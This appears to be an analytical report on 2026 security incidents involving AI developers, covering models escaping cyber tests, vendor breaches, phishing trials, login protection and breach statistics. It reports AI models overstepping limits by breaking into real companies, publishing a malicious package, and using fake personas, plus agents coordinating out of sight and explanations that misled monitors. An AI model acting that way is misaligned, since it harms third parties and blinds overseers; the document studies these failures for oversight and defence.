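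Monitoring was also unusually hard because security alarms are designed to detect hacking, which the models had been assigned to do. Irregular says that existing tools flag most of a model's legitimate moves in these tests, and Anthropic leaves its own misuse filters out of the tests partly for that reason. Irregular typically has two or three days to run thousands of simulations. The break-ins happened in fewer than one in 10,000 of the advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. METR similarly missed the theft of its key because heavy use was normal there.

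The break-ins differed from the assigned work mainly in their target. To recognise the break-ins, a monitor would have needed a list of permitted targets, and Anthropic's prompts didn't limit where Claude could look for the flag.

### The four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic counts four incidents, which took place in seven runs and involved four versions of Claude. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

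The most harmful incident began when Irregular invented a company to serve as the target and gave it a name that a real company was using. Irregular normally checks for this, but it missed the real company's little-known website. Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on the simulated target without finding the flag, then searched more widely and found the real company. It broke in during four separate runs. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and in one run it apparently deleted a user's account.

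In another test, a document told the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that didn't exist. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package under that name on PyPI, the public store that had also distributed the poisoned LiteLLM. The package ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before PyPI's automatic checks removed it. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. As with Trivy, the attacker got in through a security tool. One company's scanner leaked credentials that Claude used to enter the company's live database.

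An internal research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model then searched for the flag elsewhere, scanning about 9,000 targets and breaking into one company's systems, where it downloaded files and left a remote-control script. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

The fourth case dates from January 2026, three months before any of the others. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. It tried seven more times during the run. It also got onto an outside party's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information.

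Irregular's open connection explains only part of the January case. Anthropic later replayed the research model's run with a working way to quit without penalty if the test was broken. The model quit every time within four turns of losing its target. A reliable exit might have prevented both the 9,000-target scan and the January break-in, even with the internet connected.

### What the searches could find

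Anthropic started reviewing its logs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and reached Hugging Face. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and had found three incidents by the next day. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, contained a break-in. Four of those six came from a single test, so the average is a poor measure of how risky any particular test was.

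Anthropic initially missed the January case because the AI agents it used to save time on the search overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the transcripts in August while gathering records for an upcoming investigation by METR.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity".

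The wider scan largely answers the worry that Anthropic had searched the wrong pile. How reliably it recognises a break-in is less certain. If a scan misses each real incident with probability *m*, the chance that it finds all four known ones is

(1 − *m*)⁴

A scan that missed half of all incidents would find all four known incidents only 6% of the time, so the result is fairly strong evidence that the scan was not that bad. But a scan that missed a fifth would find all four 41% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four incidents when it designed the scan, which makes finding them again a weaker test.

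A model's account of its actions can mislead an AI reviewer. Anthropic tested one of its routine monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. Claude had written repeatedly that everything around it was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. With Claude's reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The monitor caught the research model, but probably only because that model had noticed the harm and written about it. The large scan used a different procedure and found the Mythos 5 case, but it could have missed a less obvious run with an equally convincing explanation.

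The phrase "similar or worse severity" also doesn't cover less serious cases. In October, Anthropic described further activity by its agents on websites it didn't name. The New York Times reported that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, and that none were processed. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running list of such incidents, quotes the report.

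Transcripts record what Claude sent and received, but not what happened afterwards on the machine it connected to. In January, Claude changed the outside machine's settings to make it easier to enter. Only the machine's owner could find out whether anyone else had used that change to get in before Anthropic contacted the owner seven months later.

The owners of the affected systems may not have known there was anything to look for. Anthropic contacted the first three organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not detected the activity. A count based on victims' reports would have missed the incidents at these two organisations. The techniques were basic, such as exploiting weak passwords, and organisations with weak passwords are perhaps also less likely to notice an intruder. PyPI's checks caught the harmful package, but nobody seems to have traced it to an AI company's test.

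### One vendor and four developers

Irregular told the other affected labs in late July, around the time Anthropic alerted it. Their disclosures came out over the next seven weeks:

| Developer | Made public | What its model did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July; fourth case in September | Broke into outside systems in four incidents |
| OpenAI | Early August | Exploited a real website whose name matched the fictional target's |
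| Meta | 5 August | Exploited a flaw in another company's service |
| Google | 18 September | Entered three companies' systems, stopping once it recognised that they were real |

OpenAI's model was GPT-5.6 Sol, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. Meta's was reportedly Muse Spark 1.1. An Irregular spokesperson called the Meta incident the "exact same evaluation", according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Google had known about its cases since July but disclosed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked, explaining that its model had done no harm and had stopped each time.

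News reports had presented these incidents as separate escapes by different models. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that they were mostly one problem at one supplier, and so are better evidence of how labs manage suppliers than of what models can do. This matches the earlier calculation, in which partners with a shared vendor all fail together. But sharing a vendor also helped here, because one customer's search uncovered a fault that affected three others, and Irregular had to repair it only once.

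The discovery depended a lot on luck. Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. That disclosure had nothing to do with Irregular, although OpenAI was one of Irregular's affected customers.

Irregular and Anthropic don't quite agree on how much went wrong. Irregular says the issue came from a single test, in which the model helps a malicious employee reach a company's data, and it blames "human oversight" for the clash of names. Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. The name clash explains what Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's model did, but not the harmful package, the scan of 9,000 targets or the January case, in which Claude was looking for other things. All of these cases involved the open connection, so "one issue" is a fair description of the connection but not of the name clash.

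A detail in Anthropic's records supports Irregular's statement that several customers' models attacked the same website. When Opus 4.7 got into the real company's system, it found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com" (CTF stands for "capture the flag"). Anthropic suspects that other AI runs had left them there. Some may have come from Claude's own runs, since it broke in four times.

Like Irregular, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI mistakenly let a model out of its test environment, because the list of permitted connections was too broad, according to EDRM (2026). In an initial scan of its own tests, METR found no sign that agents had hacked anyone.

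### Was it the set-up or the model?

At first Anthropic mainly blamed the set-up. In its July report, it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model, and an alignment failure is when the model itself behaves in ways its developer doesn't want. There was a reasonable case for this view, since Anthropic had told Claude that there was no internet access, asked it to hack something and set no boundaries. Good tests also look realistic, so a target that looked real could still have been part of the test.

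On 31 August Anthropic changed its position. It still described a failure of operational security, but it now also named two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, meaning that Claude read the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. On 9 September Anthropic published a much longer assessment and conceded that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

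The September assessment is based largely on replays, in which staff restarted a model from a chosen point in a recorded run, changed some of the evidence it saw and checked whether it acted differently.

The results for Mythos 5 are the most troubling. Anthropic showed the outputs from the original run, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly said so about only 1%. In one set of replays, staff stopped just before the model committed to publishing the package and added clearer evidence that the network was real. This raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. When the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, the model never used its original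 route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it, because the name matched and the connection worked. In replays, Claude acted against the company about 69% of the time. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut this to 23%, and a note from the operator cut it to zero.

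These results also undermine the July report's cautious suggestion that more advanced models might behave better. Anthropic based this on the research model, which was the newest of the three and the only one to stop on recognising a real target. When staff replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so it may have stopped in the original run by chance.

Anthropic's replays changed one thing at a time, which helps separate faults in the set-up from faults in the model. Closing the connection would have prevented all four incidents, as Anthropic believes. Better instructions would have helped, but not reliably. A reminder to touch only the listed systems stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when given immediately before the next action, but in 40% when given three turns earlier.

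Changing the model also makes a large difference. Anthropic built simulated versions of a badly configured test and measured how often each model did something severely harmful:

| Model | Share of runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |

The percentages are probably too high, because the software that ran these tests tried to provoke bad behaviour. A model that decides it is in a simulation is also right in these tests. But the set-up alone can't explain a gap as wide as 12% to 82%, because every model was given the same kind of broken test.

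So the open connection made the incidents possible, and the model's conduct determined how likely they were and how far they went. The September results seem hard to reconcile with Irregular's view that the episode reveals nothing notable about any model's behaviour. Irregular is right that the website was easy to break into, but the replays tested what the models were willing to do rather than what they were able to do.

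Anthropic had some reason to prefer its first explanation, since a misunderstanding with a vendor is easier to fix than a flaw in a model it sells. Anthropic revised that explanation within six weeks, which makes the later account more credible, though it is still the company's account of its own product.

### What outsiders can check

Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, asked Anthropic for its logs in August but didn't get them. Anthropic had said that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the incidents. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) objected that nobody outside the company could evaluate that claim while Anthropic withheld the logs. He added that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught it.

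Casar also complained that Anthropic hadn't said whether it could confirm that there were only three incidents. Anthropic disclosed the fourth a week later.

The September assessment addressed some of the objections. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so others can now check its reading of the harmful package case. It also reported that, in its tests, the misuse filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents almost at once, partly because the prompts openly described a hacking exercise. A separate safeguard in Claude Code, which reviews actions the agent takes on its own, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's. The original assurance therefore holds for the misuse filters, though it still depends on Anthropic's own tests, and Anthropic has published only one of the seven transcripts.

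Casar asked whether anyone had kept network logs of the test environments and whose job it was to read them, a question that deserves more attention than it has received. A network log lists every outgoing connection, so a persuasive explanation from the model can't hide one. Anthropic's published searches all relied on transcripts. Comparing the transcripts with network logs would be a much better check on the count than searching the transcripts again.

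METR agreed to investigate all four incidents. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question staff about confidential matters. METR's findings don't appear to be public yet. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, can't substitute for those findings. It was based only on the risk report itself, under an older agreement that gave METR less access and allowed Anthropic to veto publication.

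### Hugging Face and the UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from an environment that was supposed to be isolated and had only a few permitted connections. One of these led to a service that supplied software packages, and the agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in that service. A technical safeguard failed in this case, and a careful check of the settings would have found nothing wrong. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular stressed that its own case was not a "sandbox escape" of this kind.

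But people and a misconfigured service also played a part in the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Casar's letter notes that, by OpenAI's own account, one of its teams had seen the agents communicating in late May, but the people who could have acted didn't learn how significant this was. After escaping OpenAI's environment through the unknown flaw, the agents launched their attack from a misconfigured service at Modal, a cloud company. Willison quotes Modal's technology chief as saying that a customer had left the service open to anyone on the internet.

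Hugging Face's own security team noticed the intrusion and began containing it before OpenAI said anything publicly. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed theirs, although the intruders used much simpler methods. The Hugging Face attack lasted several days and involved many agents, so it presumably left more to notice.

Britain's AI Security Institute gave its agents internet access deliberately, not through a hidden flaw or a wrong setting, and turned off the developers' misuse filters. In tests from 25 to 28 July, it found 19 instances of unauthorised action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. Most involved Mythos 5 and a few involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's first search had found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, but it counted only successful intrusions, while the institute counted any unauthorised action, so the two rates aren't comparable.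 The institute believes its agents' attempts all failed and did no real harm.

The institute's tests weaken the argument that Claude misbehaved because Anthropic had misinformed it about the internet. The institute intended Mythos 5 to have internet access, and the model still targeted real people. It tried to get harmful code into a stranger's open-source project and invented a second person to vouch for it. The institute is unsure how far the model understood that the people were real. Newer models have since behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may be better trained, or they may be better at telling when someone is testing them. If they are recognising tests, their good behaviour in them would be a poor guide to what they do elsewhere.

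## What intrusion tests and experiments show

In an intrusion test, outsiders try to break into a company's systems with its permission and report what they find. Testers can try several routes, whereas incident reports usually describe only the one that worked. Controlled experiments change one condition and measure the result, but those on phishing and logins took place at hospitals and ordinary companies, not AI developers.

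### Cathedral's test of Anthropic

In October 2026 a startup called Cathedral told Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral sells security tools to businesses and the US government. Its founders are four former employees of the Department of Government Efficiency, including Marko Elez, who had published one of xAI's keys the year before. Nearly everything public about the test comes from a draft report that the Washington Post reviewed and from Anthropic's reply to it.

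The agents worked under an Anthropic programme that rewards people for finding flaws in its security. They exploited weaknesses in business software that Anthropic buys from vendors, and in less than 12 hours found paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic said that Cathedral had earlier spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*).

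Anthropic presumably meant this as a defence of its own software, but it is also some of the most direct evidence that vendors are the weaker point. The same team attacked the same company by both routes, so differences in skill or motive can't easily explain why only one worked.

How much should one such contrast count? Suppose that "several days" means three, or six periods of 12 hours, and that the two routes are equally weak, with a chance *q* of giving way in any period. The chance of six failures on one route followed by a success on the other is

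(1 − *q*)⁶ · *q*

This is at most about 6% for any value of *q*, so the result looks hard to explain unless the vendor route was weaker.

But that calculation treats Cathedral as the only team that tried. Security companies publicise their successes, and we rarely hear from a team that spent 12 hours on a developer's vendors and failed. If *q* were only 2%, six failures in a row on Anthropic's own software would be 89% likely, and the quick success could have been one lucky result among dozens of unreported attempts. Cathedral may also have learned something useful about Anthropic in its first few days, or put more agents on the second attempt, and only Anthropic has described the failed attempts.

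A fairer comparison would require giving several teams equal time on each route, in random order, and publishing the failures too. This would be awkward to arrange because a developer generally can't authorise attacks on its vendors' systems. The same restriction may also leave the vendor route less thoroughly tested than the developer's own software.

### What Anthropic and Cathedral dispute

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contacts at customers and partners and some basic user account records. It said the researchers did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Cathedral's draft describes a severe mismatch between new attack methods and the defences around some of America's most vulnerable technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications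 for national security.

The access included no weights or code, which is important, but its seriousness also depends on what the Slack messages contained. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Post's findings, the messages included discussions of advanced AI models. Nobody outside the two companies knows whether they revealed a training method.

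They also disagree about how Cathedral behaved. Anthropic says Cathedral didn't fully follow the programme's rules or disclose everything it had done inside Anthropic's systems. Cathedral says it kept its data access to the absolute minimum, in line with good research practice. Both could be true, because a team can open very few files and still not report everything it did. A log of the agents' actions would settle much of this, but neither side has published one.

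Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, quotes an Anthropic spokesperson saying that monitoring "flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us" and that the company shut off access the same day. This is better detection than in most of the earlier vendor cases. But "some" means other activity may have gone unnoticed, and it is unclear whether Anthropic would have acted as quickly without Cathedral's report. Anthropic says it has no evidence that anyone else exploited the flaws. It disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed repairs.

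Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft for the Post and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. Stamos considered connections between outside applications and a company's systems a risk for everyone, but thought the findings exposed lapses in how Anthropic managed its software vendors and that the company could have done better. This is the most useful judgement available because Stamos had seen the draft and was not selling the test or defending against it.

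Both companies had a lot at stake. Cathedral has raised $160 million and sells protection against the kind of attack it demonstrated. One of its founders, Gavin Kliger, was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic before leaving government. Anthropic needs customers to trust it with their data. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), the report was still a draft in late October. No final version appears to be public. Cathedral says it informed the vendors, but it hasn't named them or described the flaws.

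### Hacktron's test of OpenAI

A test of OpenAI three months earlier, in July 2026, is better documented. Three researchers at the security company Hacktron used Claude to get from OpenAI's public discussion forum to its internal code in under 72 hours. The forum ran on Discourse, a widely used product that relied on an image-reading component with a flaw. According to *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026), a fix already existed but hadn't reached the version that OpenAI's forum ran on.

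To get beyond the forum, the researchers used a weakness in OpenAI's single sign-on, a service that lets people use one account to enter several sites. The weakness let them into the ChatGPT accounts of people who had logged in to the forum, including some OpenAI employees. One employee's account was connected to the company's code storage, and the researchers proved their access by proposing a harmless change. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) calls the sign-on weakness a misconfiguration.

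CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* puts the AI tool in the headline, and Trent objects that this account is incomplete. Trent blames a supply-chain failure and a failure to control identities, which any competent security programme should have handled. That seems right about how the researchers got in, but Claude affected how quickly they did it. An older model, Opus 4.8, found the flaw but couldn't produce a reliable attack. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that the researchers built a working one overnight after Anthropic released Opus 5. A vendor that takes weeks to install a patch is in much more danger if attackers can build a working attack overnight.

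The 72 hours started when the team began examining the image flaw. Bradbury reports that Hacktron had been looking for weaknesses at leading AI developers for a few months by then, so the figure is weak evidence of how long an average attempt would take.

OpenAI fixed its part about 14 hours after the first report and paid $6,500. Unlike Anthropic and Cathedral, the two companies seem to agree on what happened. The test got closer to valuable material than Cathedral's apparently did, and it relied on both a vendor's flaw and a mistake by OpenAI. Fixing the sign-on would have confined the intruders to the forum even if the next flaw in Discourse had gone unfixed for months.

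### Training people to spot phishing

Many attacks on vendors begin with phishing, as Mixpanel's did, and organisations usually respond by training staff. Two common forms are a yearly course and embedded training, in which the employer sends fake phishing emails and shows a lesson to anyone who falls for one.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested a yearly training course and embedded phishing training. Over eight months, they sent ten fake phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a large Californian hospital system, who were randomly assigned to different kinds of embedded training or to none. Employees who were assigned embedded training failed 1.7 percentage points less often than those who weren't. The researchers found no significant link between how recently employees had taken the yearly course and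 how likely they were to fail, but this evidence is a little weaker because employees weren't randomly assigned a date for the course.

The wording of the email mattered far more than the training. Under 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update an Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. That gap is roughly 17 times the effect of the training. By the end of the study, more than half the employees had clicked at least once.

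One reason is that people hardly looked at the lessons. About three-quarters of users spent a minute or less on the page, and a third closed it immediately. People who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later, but this may be due less to the lesson than to the fact that people who finish lessons are probably more careful to begin with. The figure is still sometimes cited as a sign that better lessons would work.

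An earlier study, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), followed 14,773 employees of a large company in logistics, finance, transport and IT services for 15 months. Employees who received embedded training became more likely to fall for phishing. The lessons were voluntary, and the researchers suggest that the lessons may have given people a false sense that the IT department was protecting them. About a third of the participants clicked on at least one dangerous email, and about a quarter also did something harmful, such as entering a password.

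The same experiment tested warnings that appeared above suspicious emails. These did reduce dangerous behaviour, and a short warning worked about as well as one that listed the reasons for suspicion. A warning still relies on the reader, but it appears when they are deciding what to do, so they don't have to remember a lesson from months earlier.

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) helps explain these results. It separated the content of embedded training from the reminder that phishing exists, and found that any benefit came from the reminder. Employees rarely read the content, and rewards for good behaviour didn't help. The problem seems to be inattention much more than lack of knowledge, so making the lessons compulsory is unlikely to solve it.

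Even a larger training effect might not protect a vendor, because an attacker often needs only one person to make a mistake. If an attacker sends phishing messages to 50 employees who each have a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. If training lowers each person's chance by 1.7 points, the chance that at least one clicks falls to 98.7%.

One alert employee is also enough to raise the alarm. Lain and colleagues gave staff a button for reporting suspicious emails, and found that the company could detect a new campaign within a few minutes. Staff kept using the button throughout the study. Reporting demands much less of people than training does, because it works even if nearly everyone ignores the button, as long as a few employees use it and somebody reads their reports.

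### Phishing written by AI

Advice about phishing used to include looking for bad spelling and impersonal greetings. AI models make few such mistakes and can search the internet for details about the recipient.

Heiding, Lermen, Kao and colleagues (2024) measured the result in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Spear phishing is phishing written for a particular person. They divided 101 volunteers into four groups:

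| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular (a generic phishing email) | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI, with no human help | 54% |
| AI, with a human checking and correcting it | 56% |

With only about 25 people in each group, each of the higher figures could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points. The study therefore shows that personal emails beat a generic one, but it is too small to show that AI and human experts are equally good. The AI did the research and writing itself, which is new and makes it affordable to send a personal email to everyone at a small vendor. If the 54% click rate is right, a thief who wrote to three such people would have a 90% chance of getting at least one click, compared with 32% for the generic email.

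In 2025 Heiding and the news agency Reuters sent chatbot-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. The two tests used different people and messages, so the lower rate doesn't contradict the earlier one. Both tests are also dated, because current models write and research much better than those of 2024. Many more people wouldn't necessarily click, though, since a good human-written email already fooled about half.

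### Asking for a second proof

Some people will give away their passwords, and multi-factor authentication is meant to make those passwords useless to intruders. The largest published study of how well this works is Microsoft's *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Romero, Bertoli and colleagues, 2023). It examined business accounts that had shown suspicious activity and estimated that the risk of takeover was 99.22% lower for those with multi-factor authentication. Among accounts whose passwords had already leaked, the risk was 98.56% lower.

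Accounts with the second proof were taken over about 1/128 as often as accounts without it, and about 1/69 as often where the password had leaked. This wasn't a randomized experiment, and a company that requires a second proof probably takes other precautions as well. Microsoft also sells the product. But other precautions would have to be remarkably effective to explain a difference this large.

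Most attacks on ordinary accounts are automated and move on when blocked, but an intruder who wants something from a particular AI developer may keep trying. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko, Ranieri and colleagues, 2019) separated automated from targeted attacks, using more than 350,000 attempts to hijack Google accounts. A code sent by text message stopped all the automated attempts and 96% of bulk phishing, but only 76% of targeted attacks. A prompt on the user's phone stopped 90% of targeted attacks. Google found no successful phishing among people who used only hardware keys.

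Hardware keys do better because they check the website's address and give a fake site nothing that the real one would accept. A person can type a code from their phone into a convincing fake website, and the thief can quickly pass it on to the real one.

A phishing attack in 2022 came close to being a natural experiment on hardware login keys. Employees of two internet companies, Twilio and Cloudflare, received similar text messages leading to fake login pages, and some at each company entered their passwords. The attackers got into Twilio's systems and reached customers' data. The two companies differed in other ways, but at Cloudflare the attackers had three employees' working passwords and still couldn't log in, because every login also required a hardware key.

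None of this protects copied session tokens or API keys.

### Leaking keys on purpose

Several security companies have deliberately published working keys to cloud accounts they monitored, to see how soon somebody would use them. In a 2023 experiment by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, thieves found Amazon keys on GitHub and began using them within five minutes. Entro Security ran a similar experiment in 2025 to study the theft of AI access. The first attempts to use its keys came after 17 minutes on average, and after nine minutes in the fastest case. Some thieves first checked which AI models the key could access.

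How quickly thieves find and use a leaked key depends heavily on where it was leaked. Clutch Security (2024) left keys on many kinds of site and found that thieves used those on GitHub within minutes but took hours or days to find others on less popular sites. The companies that ran these tests all sell products that deal with leaked keys, and their samples were small. The finding is still easy to believe because they recorded real attempts to use the keys, and three companies got similar results on GitHub.

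These timings make regular key replacement look much less useful against public leaks. If a developer replaces each key every 90 days, a key that leaks at a random moment will work for another 45 days on average. A thief who finds it after 17 minutes can use it for almost all of that time. Replacement ends abuse that nobody has noticed, but only an automatic response can be quick enough to prevent abuse. Amazon scans GitHub for its own keys and restricts the ones it finds, usually within minutes and without waiting for the owner to act.

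They also make the exposure of xAI's first leaked key, which stayed usable on GitHub for about two months, look more serious. Thieves may have searched less actively for xAI's keys than for Amazon's, which are easier to recognise and turn into money, but it would be unwise to assume that only GitGuardian found it.

### Careful people and careful design

The hospital's 1.7 points and Microsoft's 99% are not directly comparable, because the first is based on clicks, many of which don't lead to a takeover, and the second on accounts taken over. Comparing relative reductions is fairer, but even the best training result, a 19% reduction among people who finished an interactive lesson, is far below 99%. No plausible correction for the weaknesses of either study would make the reduction from training the larger one.

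| Measure | What it needs from each person | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly course | Remembering it for months | No significant effect at the hospital |
| Embedded training | Reading the lesson and applying it later | 1.7 points fewer failures at the hospital; more failures in the company-wide study |
| Warning on the email | Noticing it at the time | Fewer dangerous actions |
| Reporting button | Nothing from most people | Detection within minutes |
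| Second proof at login | Not passing it to a thief | About 99% fewer takeovers |
| Hardware key | Having it to hand | No successful phishing in Google's study |

Measures generally get better results when they require less of each person. This is why Chapanis's rubber wheel on the B-17's landing-gear switch worked, and why pinned versions protected some of LiteLLM's customers.

Security measures that don't rely on users being careful still have to be set up carefully. OpenAI's single sign-on spares people from managing many passwords and gives the company one place to enforce its rules, but a mistake in it allowed a forum login to be used to access internal code. Relying on a few engineers is usually better than relying on thousands of employees, because the engineers can test their work and correct it once for everyone. But they do have to test and correct it, because a mistake they miss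 can affect everyone.

These trials are evidence against relying on training to stop phishing. Training may still be worth keeping for purposes they didn't measure, such as making sure staff know where the reporting button is and what they may share with a vendor.

### From hospitals to AI developers

Employees of AI developers probably know more about computers than hospital staff do, and Lain and colleagues found that people with better computer skills fell for phishing less often. That would help, but not enough if one mistake lets an intruder in. The attackers are also likely to be better. Someone after an unreleased model can spend weeks studying a few employees, so Google's figures for targeted attacks are a better guide than Microsoft's average.

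The results probably apply better to vendors than to developers. A help-desk company or an analytics firm employs much the same mix of people as the company Lain and colleagues studied. The most vulnerable employees in that study were those who used a computer daily for repetitive tasks in one specialised program. Some data-labelling work sounds similar, but many labellers are lawyers, doctors or other specialists, and nobody seems to have tested them.

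The measures that work best are harder to apply to contractors. Someone who grades answers for three clients from a personal laptop may use a private email account, where no employer can add a warning or a reporting button. Hardware keys for Mercor's 30,000 paid contractors, at an assumed $30 each, would cost $900,000. Mercor pays those contractors more than that each day, so the obstacle is more likely to be mailing and replacing the keys than their price.

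The leaked-key experiments apply most directly to AI labs, because thieves test a key from an AI developer's vendor the same way they test any other. The phishing trials have almost no bearing on misconfigurations. Anthropic's draft announcements became public without anyone deceiving its staff, so they would have been exposed even if staff had spotted every fake email.

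## What counts across many breaches show

The phishing trials measured how often people make one kind of mistake, but not how many real breaches begin with it. The best-known count of that kind is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). Verizon, an American telecoms company that also sells security services, gathers cases from almost 100 organisations, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate break-ins. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. The 2025 edition covered 12,195, according to SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026).

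Verizon counts an incident as a breach only when it can confirm that data reached someone unauthorised. The leaks of keys to xAI's models on GitHub would not count, because nobody has confirmed that an outsider used the keys.

| Share of breaches | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Began with an exploited software flaw | 20% | 31% |
| Began with stolen credentials | 22% | 13% |
| Began with phishing | 16% | 16% |
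| Involved a third party | 30% | 48% |
| Involved a "human element" | 60% | 62% |

Verizon's figures for how breaches began leave out staff errors and deliberate misuse by insiders, which it counts separately, so they don't show how common misconfigurations are. Errors cause about 8% of all breaches, and the most common are sending data to the wrong person, misconfiguring a system and losing a device. Insider misuse accounts for less than 4%. Nearly all the breaches caused by errors exposed personal data, probably because companies have to report those, whereas an AI developer that leaves research files open may not have to notify anyone.

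Stolen credentials fell partly because Verizon changed its method, adding "pretexting", in which the attacker talks to the victim under a false identity, as a separate starting point for breaches. Without that change, the figure for stolen credentials would have been 16% instead of 13%. Intruders abused credentials at some stage in 39% of breaches, often after getting in another way.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, publishes the other widely used count. *M-Trends 2026* draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, but readers can't tell from that total how many breaches each percentage represents. Among cases where Mandiant could identify how attackers got in, they exploited a flaw in 32%, used voice phishing in 11%, stolen credentials in 9% and email phishing in 6%. The share for stolen credentials was 16% the year before.

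ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ranked the causes of intrusions very differently from Mandiant in its *Threat Landscape 2025*. It attributed about 60% of intrusions to phishing and about 21% to exploited flaws. ENISA's phishing category is broad, including voice phishing and malicious adverts, but Mandiant's nearest equivalents add up to only about 25%, so the difference must come from the choice of cases as well as the definitions.

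### Why one count of vendor breaches is 48% and another is 5%

The share of breaches in Verizon's reports that involved a third party has more than tripled in two years. It had doubled from 15% to 30% in the previous edition, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). But Mandiant traced only 5% of its 2025 cases to a third party.

Verizon's category is much wider. It includes breaches in which a vendor held the stolen data, breaches in which the intruder used a vendor's connection or credentials to get into a customer's systems, and breaches through a flaw in a vendor's product. The Mixpanel and LiteLLM breaches would both count, but so would an attack on a company that hadn't updated its copy of Microsoft SharePoint.

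Verizon says that most of its exploited-flaw cases belong in the third-party category. Exploited flaws featured in 32% of breaches, so they could make up between a third and two-thirds of the 48% that involved a third party. They could also explain much of the latest increase, since the third-party share rose by 18 percentage points and the share of breaches that began with an exploited flaw rose by 11.

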